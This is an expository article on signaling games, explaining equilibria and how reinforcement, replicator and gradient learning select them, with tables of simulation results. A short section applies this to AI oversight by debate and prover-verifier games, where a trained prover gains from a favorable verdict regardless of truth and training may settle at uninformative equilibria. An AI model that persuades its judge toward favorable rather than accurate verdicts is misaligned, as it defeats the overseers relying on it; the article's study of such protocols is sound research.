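# Which equilibria learning reaches in signaling games, and what this predicts for trained debaters and provers

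## Signaling games, their equilibria and the learning rules applied to them

In a signaling game, an informed sender sends a message and an uninformed receiver acts on it. For example, a monkey that has spotted a leopard gives a call, and the others climb a tree or stay where they are. A job applicant who knows her own ability shows a diploma to an employer, who cannot observe that ability directly and decides whether to hire her. Biologists, economists and philosophers use these games to study how information passes between parties who may or may not want the same thing.

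Most signaling games have more than one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Depending on the equilibrium, the receiver may end up knowing everything the sender knows, part of it, or nothing. Equilibrium analysis identifies these outcomes but does not determine which one two learners will reach if they begin with no shared understanding and adjust by trial and error. This question matters for AI supervision because some proposals for supervising capable models involve training one model to persuade another model, or a person, and rely on the training to end at an equilibrium where the persuasion gives the receiver accurate information.

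### The Lewis game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest signaling game in *Convention* (1969). W. V. Quine had doubted that words could get their meaning by agreement, because people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis replied that a convention can also be the stable outcome of repeated interaction, without any agreement (Huttegger 2007, *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*).

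The game begins when nature picks one of N states of the world, each with equal probability. The sender observes the state and chooses one of N signals. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. The choice of signal does not itself affect the payoffs, and no signal has a meaning before play begins.

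A sender's strategy assigns a signal to every state, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to every signal, so each player has N^N strategies: 4 with two states, 27 with three. Sender strategy s and receiver strategy r earn both players the same expected payoff,

u(s, r) = (1/N) × (number of states i for which r(s(i)) is the right act).

For two states, with signals A and B, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, write out all sixteen combinations:

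| | R1: A→act 1, B→act 2 | R2: A→act 2, B→act 1 | R3: always act 1 | R4: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: state 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S2: state 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S3: always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S4: always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The pairs (S1, R1) and (S2, R2) are both signaling systems, equilibria in which each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. They differ only in which signal stands for which state. Lewis's point was that this makes the meaning of the signals purely conventional.

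S3 with R4 is an example of total pooling (also called babbling), an equilibrium in which messages carry no information about the state. The sender always sends A, the receiver always does act 2, and they succeed in half the rounds by chance. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal never varies.

Partial pooling, in which signals distinguish some states but not others, needs at least three states. Suppose the sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and sometimes signal 2 and sometimes signal 3 in state 3. The players waste a signal by using two for state 3, which leaves only one for states 1 and 2. The receiver does act 3 after signal 2 or 3, and after signal 1 does act 1 with probability y and act 2 otherwise. The receiver therefore acts correctly with probability y in state 1, 1 − y in state 2 and 1 in state 3, so the expected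 payoff is (1 + y + 1 − y)/3 = 2/3 for any y.

### Strict equilibria and costless drift

Signaling systems differ from the other equilibria in their payoff and in being strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. For example, a sender in the S1–R1 system who switches to always sending A lowers their payoff from 1 to 1/2. Huttegger proves that a pair of strategies in a Lewis game is a signaling system if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

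At a pooling equilibrium, deviating does not lower a player's payoff. In S3 with R4, for example, the receiver always does act 2, so every sender strategy earns 1/2 and the sender may drift to S1 by accident. If she does, the receiver can raise both payoffs to 1 by switching from R4 to R1, which takes the players from babbling to perfect communication.

In the partial pooling example, the players can also change their strategies without either gaining or losing. The sender can shift between signals 2 and 3 in state 3, and the receiver can change y, so the equilibrium is one point on a surface of equilibria with payoff 2/3. There is no selection pressure along that surface, so small accidents can move the players along it, which Huttegger calls neutral drift. They can reach the edge, where one signal is no longer used and a better convention can take it over.

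In signaling games of pure common interest, an equilibrium is strict exactly when it is fully informative. Huttegger and colleagues (2009) point out that partial pooling equilibria can also be strict once sender and receiver want different things. Strictness therefore does not guarantee full communication in general.

### What it means for learning to select an equilibrium

Learners may not reach a signaling system, even though it is the best outcome for everybody and no one has a reason to leave it. The table shows two signaling systems, and if the sender settles on S1 from one while the receiver settles on R2 from the other, they get every round wrong.

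Lewis's answer relied on the players' common knowledge of the game and on salience, meaning that one convention stands out to everybody. The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that such knowledge may presuppose the mutual understanding that the theory is meant to explain. He turned to evolution instead, and claimed in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". He based this partly on the fact that signaling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies of these games, which means that a few mutants cannot displace them. He later asked, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, how far the result generalizes. Stability describes what happens to players who are already at an equilibrium, but whether they get there depends on where they start and how they adjust. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, therefore decline to take it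 "on faith" that players will reach the best equilibrium.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium, or of a set of equilibria, is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends there. The larger the share of starting points in an equilibrium's basin, the more strongly the learning rule selects it. If the rule involves chance, the probability of ending at each equilibrium takes the place of basin size. If players never stop making random mistakes, the process never settles, so theorists look for stochastically stable states, which keep positive long-run probability as the mistake rate goes to zero. In the model of *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), the learners spend almost all their time in such states when exploration is rare. A stochastically stable state can be the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice when players are unsure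 what the others will do, rather than the equilibrium with the highest payoffs.

Signaling systems are asymptotically stable, so every path that starts near one converges to it. Many partial pooling equilibria are only Liapunov stable, which means that paths starting near one stay close but need not converge to it. As a set, these equilibria can still have a basin of positive size.

### Four learning rules

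**Roth-Erev learning.** This is reinforcement learning in which an action is chosen with probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, apply it to the two-state game by means of urns, and Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extend it to any number of states and signals. The sender has one urn per state, holding balls labeled with signals. The receiver has one urn per signal, holding balls labeled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Let V(i, j) be the number of balls linking state i with signal j. The two players' counts always agree, because they succeed together. Then

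- in state i, the sender sends signal j with probability V(i, j) / Σ_l V(i, l);
- on signal j, the receiver does act k with probability V(k, j) / Σ_l V(l, j);
- after a success each player returns the ball and adds another like it, and after a failure nothing changes.

Here are three possible rounds with two states. The probability of each draw stands in brackets.

| Round | State | Signal drawn | Act drawn | Balls added | Chance of success next round |
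|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | A (1/2) | 1 (1/2) | A in the sender's urn 1, act 1 in the receiver's urn A | 37/72, or 0.514 |
| 2 | 2 | A (1/2) | 1 (2/3) | none | 0.514 |
| 3 | 2 | B (1/2) | 2 (1/2) | B in the sender's urn 2, act 2 in the receiver's urn B | 5/9, or 0.556 |

After round 3, the sender's urns favor A in state 1 and B in state 2 by two balls to one, and the receiver's urns match. The pair now succeeds in state 1 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, where the first term is success through A and the second is success through B. The probability is the same in state 2. The players have started toward the S1–R1 system only because A happened to work first.

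In round 2, the receiver could instead have drawn act 2 from urn A, with probability 1/3, and the round would have been a success. Both players would then have added a ball tying A to state 2, although A already had an extra ball for state 1. The chance of success in the next round would have fallen from 0.514 to exactly 1/2. A lucky success can thus reinforce pooling. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff never falls on average despite such setbacks, but this does not guarantee that it reaches its maximum.

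Players can follow the rule without knowing that they are in a game with someone else. Learning also slows over time, because adding one ball changes the odds a lot in an urn of three but hardly at all in an urn of three thousand. Early chance outcomes therefore have more influence than later ones.

**Two-population replicator dynamics.** Replace the two individuals with two very large populations, one of senders and one of receivers, who meet at random. Let x_i be the share of senders using strategy S_i and y_j the share of receivers using R_j. Write W(S_i) for the average payoff of S_i against the current receivers, and W(S) for the average over all senders. A strategy's share grows at the rate by which its payoff exceeds the population average:

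dx_i/dt = x_i [W(S_i) − W(S)], dy_j/dt = y_j [W(R_j) − W(R)].

Suppose 40% of senders use S1 and 20% use each of the other three strategies, and likewise 40% of receivers use R1 and 20% use each of the others. Then S1 earns 0.6, S2 earns 0.4, the two pooling strategies earn 0.5, and the average is 0.52. The share of S1 grows at a rate of 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.032, and the other three shrink, S2 fastest. The equations describe differential reproduction, but they also fit a population whose members imitate whoever does well. Their main limitation is that they can't introduce new strategies, because each strategy's growth is multiplied by its current share x_i, so a share of zero stays at zero.

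**Replicator dynamics with mutation.** Adding a small rate of random change repairs this. In the form that Huttegger and colleagues (2014) use, the sender equation becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i [W(S_i) − W(S)] + ε(1 − n x_i),

where n is the number of strategies and ε the mutation rate. The receivers have a matching equation with their own rate, δ. The new term pushes every strategy toward an equal share of 1/n, upward if it is rarer than that and downward if it is more common. Against strong selection a tiny ε hardly matters. On a surface of pooling equilibria, where selection is absent, it is the only force left and decides where the population goes. For this reason small changes to the learning rule can change the outcome of a signaling game qualitatively, which is unusual among the games that evolutionary theorists study.

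**Gradient steps on a policy.** Machine-learning systems mostly learn this way. The sender's policy q_S(s | i) gives the probability of signal s in state i, the receiver's policy q_R(a | s) gives the probability of act a on signal s, and each player repeatedly moves its probabilities a little in the direction that raises its expected payoff. With π(i) for the probability of state i, and u_S and u_R for the payoffs, the two gradients are

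- sender, for signal s in state i: π(i) Σ_a u_S(i, s, a) q_R(a | s);
- receiver, for act a on signal s: Σ_i π(i) q_S(s | i) u_R(i, s, a).

In a Lewis game with two equally likely states, if the receiver takes act 1 with probability 0.6 after signal A and 0.4 after signal B, the sender's gradient in state 1 is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. From even odds, a gradient step of size 0.1, followed by a projection that makes the probabilities sum to one, raises the probability of sending A in state 1 from 0.5 to 0.505. If the receiver ignores signals, the two gradients are equal and the sender's strategy does not change. The receiver gets a zero gradient at any signal that is never sent, so its response to that signal does not change either.

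Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* that an equilibrium in which senders use every signal is locally stable if and only if it is strict. Their notion of stability guarantees that two standard gradient-type methods converge to the equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The more a player would lose by deviating, the larger the region from which convergence is guaranteed. Their experiments also included PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train neural networks. The learners converged reliably when the game had a single strict equilibrium, but when the only equilibrium required a sender to randomize, most of the methods failed to reach it.

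The theorem is local, and Sahitaj and colleagues show why a global version is hard to get. In one of their games, the sender does best by signaling the true state whatever the receiver does. But if both players start with the signals reversed, the sender lies consistently, so the receiver gains by reading each signal as its opposite and moves further from the truthful equilibrium. This violates the standard conditions for global convergence.

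### Judges and verifiers as receivers

Two schemes for supervising AI systems have the same structure. In a prover-verifier game, a model trained to convince (the prover) sends a message to a weaker model trained to judge correctly (the verifier). In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who wins. The state is the truth about the question, the signals are arguments, and the act is the verdict. The receiver wants a correct verdict, while the sender wants a favorable one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), for instance, the prover's incentive is to get a "yes" whatever the right answer is. With payoffs of 1 and 0, prover first, that gives:

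| | Verifier says yes | Verifier says no |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| The answer is no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The top row is a Lewis game. In the bottom row one player's gain is the other's loss, so their interests agree only when the truth favors the sender. A debate judge faces both situations at once, because the debater with the true answer shares the judge's interest and the opponent does not. Unlike messages in a Lewis game, an argument in English has meaning before training starts, and a judge may be able to check parts of it.

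Such games can have bad equilibria as well as good ones, so it matters which equilibria a guarantee covers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) gives its guarantee for a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player, here the verifier, commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best response. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a stronger criterion, under which a debate protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of the game leads the model to answer almost all questions correctly. If a protocol met this criterion, we would not need to know which equilibrium training selects.

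## Two states and two signals

The smallest game in which a signal can carry information has two states, two signals and two acts. Animals play versions of it. Female fruit flies (*Drosophila subobscura*) that have already mated, for example, signal this to approaching males. If the two states are equally likely, learners reach perfect communication from almost every starting point, but if one state is more likely, they sometimes end up ignoring the signals.

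### Equally likely states

Two numbers are enough to describe what large populations of senders and receivers earn from each other under the payoff table of the previous section. Let a = x_1 − x_2 be the lead of S1 over S2 among senders, and b = y_1 − y_2 the lead of R1 over R2 among receivers. Then

- S1 earns 1/2 + b/2, S2 earns 1/2 − b/2, and the two pooling strategies S3 and S4 earn 1/2;
- the average payoff, which is the same for senders and receivers, is W = 1/2 + ab/2.

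Under the replicator dynamics W never falls. Its rate of change is

dW/dt = Σ_i x_i [W(S_i) − W]² + Σ_j y_j [W(R_j) − W]²,

a sum of squares. The first sum is the variance of payoffs among senders and the second the variance among receivers. Senders shift toward better-paid strategies, which raises their own average, and because every success pays both players equally, it raises the receivers' average as well. In the example of the previous section, where 40% of each population used the first strategy and 20% each of the others, both sums equal 0.0056, so the average payoff of 0.52 rises at a rate of 0.0112. Since W can only rise and cannot exceed 1, the populations cannot go round in cycles. They approach a state in which all the strategies still in use earn the same.

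Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, show that the game's only Nash equilibria are the two signaling systems and a connected set of total pooling equilibria in which a and b are both zero. At the signaling systems, ab = 1 and W is at its maximum. On the pooling set, W is 1/2, and raising a and b slightly together increases W, so no point in the set is a local maximum.

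Suppose all senders always send A and all receivers always do act 2, and then 1% of the senders switch to S1 and 1% of the receivers switch to R1. An S1 sender earns 1/2 against the old receivers, the same as the other senders, and 1 against the R1 receivers, so she averages 0.505. R1 receivers have the same small advantage. Both groups grow, slowly at first and then faster, because each new S1 sender raises the payoff to R1 and each new R1 receiver raises the payoff to S1.

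The newcomers need to match, but the match need not be arranged in advance. Close to total pooling, the two leads change approximately as

da/dt = (x_1 + x_2) b/2, db/dt = (y_1 + y_2) a/2.

If a and b have the same sign, each makes the other grow. If they have opposite signs, because senders lean toward one convention and receivers toward the other, both leads shrink until one passes through zero, after which they have the same sign and grow together. Play returns to pooling only if the opposing leads start out exactly balanced. Huttegger proves the general result for a single population whose members act sometimes as senders and sometimes as receivers. The starting points that do not lead to a signaling system have measure zero, so a randomly drawn starting point leads to one with probability 1. The result carries over to two populations.

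### Two individuals learning from their successes

Chance averages out in a very large population but not for two individuals using Roth-Erev learning, so a run of lucky successes can reinforce pooling. Argiento and colleagues nevertheless prove that if every urn in this game starts with one ball of each kind, then with probability 1 the learners escape pooling and the share of successful rounds tends to 1. Each of the two signaling systems emerges with probability 1/2. Starting with other positive numbers of each kind of ball changes only the odds between the two systems.

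The proof follows four numbers, the shares of the sender's balls that link state 1 with A, state 1 with B, state 2 with A and state 2 with B. Call them x_1A, x_1B, x_2A and x_2B, and let

Q = x_1A · x_2B − x_1B · x_2A.

Q is zero exactly when the sender mixes A and B in the same proportion in both states, so the signal is uninformative. The chance of success in the next round is 1/2 + Q²/(2D), where D is the product of the shares of balls for state 1, state 2, A and B. In the worked example of the previous section, the sender's urns held two balls for state 1 with A and one of each other kind after the first round. Then Q = 1/25 and D = 36/625, so the chance of success is 37/72, as before. The players can never do worse than guessing, because their urns always match.

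The argument then goes as follows.

1. The expected change in the four shares is zero only at the two signaling systems and on the surface Q = 0. Everywhere else Q moves away from zero on average, so Q² tends to rise. A standard argument shows that Q² must converge, either to 1/16, its value at the signaling systems, or to 0.
2. Convergence to the inside of the surface has probability zero. In round n one ball moves the shares by about 1/n, and all the random movement still to come adds up to a distance of about 1/√n. Near the surface the process therefore has at least an even chance of getting a fixed multiple of 1/√n away from it. From there the average movement leads outward, and with some fixed probability the process never comes nearly as close again. A process that always has at least a certain chance of leaving for good cannot stay forever.
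3. The edges of the surface need a separate argument, because there one state or one signal accounts for almost none of the balls and the randomness that drives the escape dies out. Argiento and colleagues compare the shares with a Pólya urn, where a player draws a ball and puts it back with a copy whatever happens. The color shares of a Pólya urn settle strictly between 0 and 1. The share of balls for state 1 is steadier still, since on average it moves toward 1/2, so it cannot vanish. The same holds for the share of balls for each signal.

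The randomness in the rule thus has the same effect as the first few newcomers in a population. The theorem is about the limit and gives no estimate of how long the players need. It also assumes that the two states are equally likely.

### One state likelier than the other

Now let state 1 occur with probability p, greater than 1/2, and state 2 with probability q = 1 − p. The payoffs become

| | R1: A→act 1, B→act 2 | R2: A→act 2, B→act 1 | R3: always act 1 | R4: always act 2 |
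|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: state 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | p | q |
| S2: state 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | p | q |
| S3: always A | p | q | p | q |
| S4: always B | q | p | p | q |

With p = 1/2 this is the earlier table. With p = 0.8, a receiver who always does act 1 earns 0.8 without any communication. Suppose all receivers do this, half the senders always send A, and half always send B. A few receivers then switch to R1, doing act 1 after A and act 2 after B. Since the signals are unrelated to the state, these receivers earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With equally likely states, switching to R1 did not lower a receiver's earnings, because ignoring the signals also earned 1/2. Here the R1 receivers earn 0.3 less per round than the others, and they disappear before there are enough S1 senders to make R1 profitable. A few S1 senders earn 0.8 like the other senders, so selection does not increase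 their number.

A receiver does better by choosing act 2 after signal B only if state 2 is then more likely than state 1. State 1 starts out four times as likely, so senders must send B more than four times as often in state 2 as in state 1. A signal can therefore carry some information and still be useless to the receiver. If 70% of senders use S1 and 30% use S2, B is sent 70% of the time in state 2 and 30% of the time in state 1. A receiver who plays R1 then succeeds in 70% of rounds, less than the 80% she gets by ignoring the signal. As long as receivers ignore the signal, senders gain nothing by making it more reliable.

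Hofbauer and Huttegger examine a smaller version of the game, in which senders choose only between S1 and S2 and receivers among R1, R2 and R3. Ignoring signals entirely is an equilibrium in this version whenever the share of S1 senders is between q and p, which is 20% to 80% in the example. The equilibria strictly inside that range are Liapunov stable. The range widens as p grows and shrinks to a single point as p approaches 1/2.

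Every mixture of the two pooling strategies S3 and S4 gives an equilibrium, but some mixtures take fewer S1 newcomers to disrupt than others. Against an even split at p = 0.8, R1 becomes worth playing only once more than 60% of the senders use S1. If 95% of the old senders always send A and 5% always send B, the threshold falls to about 13%. If all the old senders always send A, any share of S1 newcomers is enough. Only the newcomers then send B, so a receiver who does act 2 after B loses nothing against the old senders and gains against the new ones. Skyrms points out that the two extremes, where all senders use the same pooling strategy, are unstable for this reason, while evolution can lead to any mixture between them.

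Huttegger proves that for every p other than 1/2, a positive share of starting points ends at pooling. His simulations suggest that as p approaches 1, this share becomes nearly as large as the share that ends at signaling. The players also lose less by pooling as p grows, because it earns them p. At p = 0.99, they miss one round in a hundred.

That comparison assumes that success is worth the same in both states. When the stakes differ, p measures a state's weight, which is its probability multiplied by its stakes. If a predator is present a tenth of the time, and recognizing it is worth nine times as much as acting correctly when it is absent, the two states have equal weight. A rare state can therefore support reliable signals if enough is at stake in it.

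Individual learners run into the same problem. With p = 0.8, the first success of two Roth-Erev learners is four times as likely to come in state 1 as in state 2, so both of the receiver's urns fill up with balls for act 1. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the receiver ends up ignoring the signal and always choosing the act that matches the more likely state. They suggest that some disturbance of the learning rule may be needed to restore reliable signaling. Barrett (2006) also finds that unequal state probabilities make pooling more likely under urn learning. Pooling becomes rarer or disappears with certain kinds of mutation, or with negative reinforcement, in which failures count against an action.

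Gradient learners can also get stuck. If the sender starts at even odds, the receiver's gradient after either signal is 0.4 for act 1 and 0.1 for act 2, by the formula in the previous section, so the receiver moves toward act 1. If it settles on act 1 before the sender has learned to separate the states, the sender's two gradients become equal and the sender stops learning too.

### What mutation changes

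To find where mutation takes the populations, Hofbauer and Huttegger use a quantity that always rises under the replicator dynamics with mutation:

V = W + ε Σ_i log x_i + δ Σ_j log y_j,

where ε is the senders' mutation rate and δ the receivers'. On the pooling set W is constant, and the logarithms are largest when all strategies are equally common. Mutation therefore draws the populations along the set to its center, where every strategy has a share of 1/4. With equally likely states this center is the only pooling point left, and it is unstable when mutation is rare. From almost every starting point the populations reach a signaling system, apart from a few mutants.

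Frequent mutation does destroy communication. In the version Skyrms describes, a share ε of all offspring get a strategy at random and the rest inherit their parent's. If the rate is the same for senders and receivers, then near the center the lead a changes at the rate (1 − ε)b/4 − εa/2, and b changes at the rate (1 − ε)a/4 − εb/2. Matching leads grow if (1 − ε)/4 exceeds ε/2, that is, if ε is below 1/3. Above that, random offspring wipe out a convention faster than selection can build it, and the center becomes stable. The equations of the previous section measure the mutation rate ε differently, and the same calculation there gives a limit of 1/16.

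With unequal states, a little mutation again leaves one central pooling point, at which the four sender strategies are equally common and nearly all receivers do the likelier act. Whether it is stable depends on p and on how often receivers mutate compared with senders. Hofbauer and Huttegger find that for small mutation rates it is stable if

δ/ε < 2(2p − 1)² / (p² + q²).

| Probability of the likelier state | Pooling is stable if δ/ε is below |
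|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 |
| approaching 1 | 2 |

If senders and receivers mutate at the same rate, pooling becomes stable once the probability p of the more likely state exceeds about 0.789. At p = 0.8, pooling and the signaling systems are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on where the populations start. If receivers mutate 10% more often than senders, pooling at p = 0.8 becomes unstable, and Hofbauer and Huttegger's simulations suggest that almost all paths then lead to signaling. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable at every p.

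The ratio matters because receiver mutation helps signaling develop, while sender mutation hinders it. Receivers who respond to signals do badly against an even mix of senders, so selection removes them and mutation replaces them. Only these receivers give senders a reason to prefer S1 to S2 or the reverse. When there are enough of them, a small lead of S1 among senders grows, which makes R1 receivers do less badly, and the lead grows further. Sender mutation reduces the lead. Hofbauer and Huttegger give the example of two species in which the receivers have a much longer generation time than the senders, and so respond too slowly to what the senders try out. Outside biology, the mutation rates can represent how often people experiment or make mistakes.

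Leaving out strategies that seem dispensable can change the threshold substantially. The smaller game, with two sender strategies and three receiver strategies, omits the pooling senders, which are equivalent to mixtures of S1 and S2, and the receiver strategy of always doing act 2, which is never a best response. In this game pooling is stable only if δ/ε is below (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 at p = 0.8, about a third of the threshold for the full game. Equal mutation rates guarantee signaling at any p in the smaller game, but only for p up to 0.789 in the full game. Huttegger and colleagues state in their review that equal rates are enough, which is correct only for the smaller game.

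Skyrms considers a remedy that does not depend on mutation rates, in which individuals in a single population meet their own type more often than they would by chance. With assortment e, an individual whose type makes up a share s of the population meets that type with probability s + e(1 − s). Suppose that the likelier state has probability 0.8 and that the natives, evenly divided between the two signals, always choose the act that suits that state. A rare newcomer with a signaling system earns 1 against her own type. Against natives she earns 0.8 as a sender and 0.5 as a receiver, or 0.65 on average, while natives earn 0.8 among themselves. She outperforms them once e exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, close to the 0.45 at which Skyrms places the switch. More unequal states require more assortment, but some degree of assortment always suffices unless one state is certain.

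## Three or more states and partial pooling

With two equally likely states, almost all learners reach perfect communication. With three, some settle on partial pooling. This happens more often as the number of states grows, unless the learners can undo what they learned early on.

### The square of equilibria that pay 2/3

The partial pooling equilibrium described in the first section looks like this:

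```
State 1 ──┐                ┌── y ─────► Act 1
          ├──► Signal 1 ───┤
State 2 ──┘                └── 1 − y ─► Act 2

          ┌── x ─────► Signal 2 ──┐
State 3 ──┤                       ├──► Act 3
          └── 1 − x ─► Signal 3 ──┘
```

Here x is the probability that the sender uses signal 2 in state 3, and y is the probability that the receiver does act 1 after signal 1. The payoff is 2/3 for any x and y, because the receiver always does the right act in state 3 and is right half the time on average across states 1 and 2.

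Neither player can do better unless the other changes too. If the sender switches to signal 2 in state 2, the receiver still does act 3, and the round fails. If the receiver switches to act 2 after signal 2, the round also fails, because the sender uses this signal only in state 3.

Since x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1, the equilibria form a square. The game has nine such squares, one for each choice of an ambiguous signal and two states that share it. At the corners of a square, the players have settled on one signal for state 3 and one act after signal 1. This leaves a signal that nobody sends and an act that nobody does, and newcomers can link the two:

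| Corner | Unused signal | State the receiver always gets wrong | Convention that can take over (state→signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1→1, 2→2, 3→3 |
| x = 0, y = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 3 | 2 | 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 3 | 1 | 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 |

At the first corner, for example, the old receivers get state 2 wrong whatever a newcomer sends, and no old sender uses signal 2. Newcomers therefore lose nothing against the old population and do better with each other, so the corner is unstable, as total pooling is with two equally likely states.

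Inside the square, the same newcomers do worse than the old population. The sender loses (1 − y)/3 per round because she gives up the receiver's lucky guesses in state 2. The receiver loses x/3 by misreading signal 2 when an old sender uses it for state 3. At the center, each loses 1/6 per round, and a newcomer on one side breaks even only if newcomers already make up a quarter of the other side. Small groups of newcomers therefore die out, and selection pushes the populations back onto the square, though not to the same point.

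Huttegger and colleagues (2009) ran the replicator dynamics in discrete time steps from random starting shares. About 4.7% of the starting points led to partial pooling, with a different resting point each time. To check whether the populations had stopped or were just moving very slowly, they calculated how small deviations from the square develop. Deviations from interior points shrink, so the populations had stopped. The calculation covered six of the 27 strategies on each side, but Huttegger and Christina Pawlowitsch used different methods to prove the result for the full game and for every Lewis game with more than two equally likely states.

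Mutation changes the outcome because selection does not act along the square. Huttegger and colleagues let 1% of offspring take a strategy at random. Only one equilibrium of the square remains, an unstable point near the center where about 97% of each population still uses the two pooling strategies. The other 3% are enough to move the populations away from it. Suppose slightly more than half of the senders use signal 3 in state 3. Receivers who take signal 2 to mean state 1 or 2 then make fewer mistakes, so more of them survive. This makes signal 2 a worse choice in state 3, so still more senders switch to signal 3. The populations move toward a corner, where a signaling system can take over. Deviations along the square grow slowly, at a rate of about 0.003, which is about one-fiftieth of the rate at which selection pulls the populations back to the square.

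This analysis also covers only the reduced game with six strategies a side. For the full game, Huttegger and colleagues conjecture that when mutation is rare, the only stable equilibria are the signaling systems with a few mutants. In their simulations with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, the populations always reached one of these equilibria.

### How often urn learners get stuck

Two individuals using Roth-Erev learning also end up in partial pooling. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the urn model for a million rounds at a time with different numbers of states:

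| States and signals | Runs that failed | Success rate of the failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4% | mostly between 3/4 and 7/8 |

Barrett describes a failed run as one with a success rate below 0.8, but his detailed results for eight states show that 59.4% is the share of runs below 7/8. The 7/8 cutoff is more sensible for eight states, since a pair that gets one state wrong still succeeds in 7/8 of rounds. Failures become more common as states are added, but each one lowers the success rate by less. All of the runs did better than guessing.

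Longer runs do not solve the problem. With four states, the failure rate falls steeply at first, while the players are still learning, and then levels off:

| Rounds per run | Failure rate | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 32.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 23.2% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 21.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 17% | 100 |
| 100 million | 19% | 100 |

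With 100 runs, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the last three rows are compatible with no change.

One of Barrett's three-state runs, in which states B and C came to share a signal, shows why the players stay stuck. After a million rounds, the sender's urn for state C held 126,805 balls for the shared signal and three for the other two signals. The receiver's urns for those two signals held about 333,000 balls, of which three were for act C. The chance that the next round would communicate state C through a different signal was about one in 13 billion, and it falls as the urns fill.

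Learning does worse when the states are not equally likely. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of five distributions, again with a million rounds per run. The average success rates in the table follow from the shares of runs.

| State probabilities | Signaling system | One state lost | Only the likeliest state right | Average success rate | Success rate without signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
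| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% | 8% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% | 37% | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With unequal probabilities, the state in which the players fail is always one of the rarer ones. In the last row, no run reached a signaling system, and 37 runs ended at 0.8, the success rate the receiver would get by ignoring the signals. Communication accounts for only 0.06 of the average success rate of 0.86.

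### Which conventions can be final

Hu and colleagues worked out which conventions urn learners can end up with for any number of states and signals, provided the states are equally likely. Draw the states in one row and the signals in another, and link a state to a signal if the balls for that pair keep a positive share in the long run. Two signals linked to the same state are synonyms, and a signal linked to several states is ambiguous. They prove the following:

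- The probability of success in the next round, which never falls on average, converges with probability 1.
- The shares of balls converge to the set of equilibria of the average motion, the points at which the expected change is zero.
- Suppose every state and every signal has a link, and no link joins a synonym to an ambiguous signal. Then the learners end at that graph with positive probability.

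Suppose the sender uses signals A and B in state 1, and also uses B in state 2. In state 1, A always succeeds but B sometimes fails, so A collects balls faster and the link between state 1 and B fades. If all the signals for a group of states are equally ambiguous, as in total pooling, the players can be at an equilibrium, but it is unstable.

Each permitted graph consists of separate groups, and each group is either one state with its signals or one signal with its states. The chances of success across a group's states add up to 1, because the receiver can act correctly for only one state per signal. The success rate is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of states. With two states and two signals, the only permitted graphs are the two signaling systems, which agrees with Argiento and colleagues' theorem for that game.

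Here is a permitted graph for five states that gives a success rate of 80%:

| States | Signals | States right on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 |
| 3 | C and D | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | E | 1 |

State 3 takes up two signals, so states 4 and 5 have to share one. The players get four states out of five right.

The number of flawed graphs grows quickly with the number of states. With three states, there are six signaling systems and nine graphs with a payoff of 2/3. With four states, there are 24 signaling systems, 144 graphs with a payoff of 3/4, and 16 with a payoff of 1/2. These counts are not probabilities. With three states, learners reach a signaling system in nine runs out of ten, even though flawed graphs outnumber signaling systems. The theorem does not give the probabilities, so we rely on simulations to estimate them.

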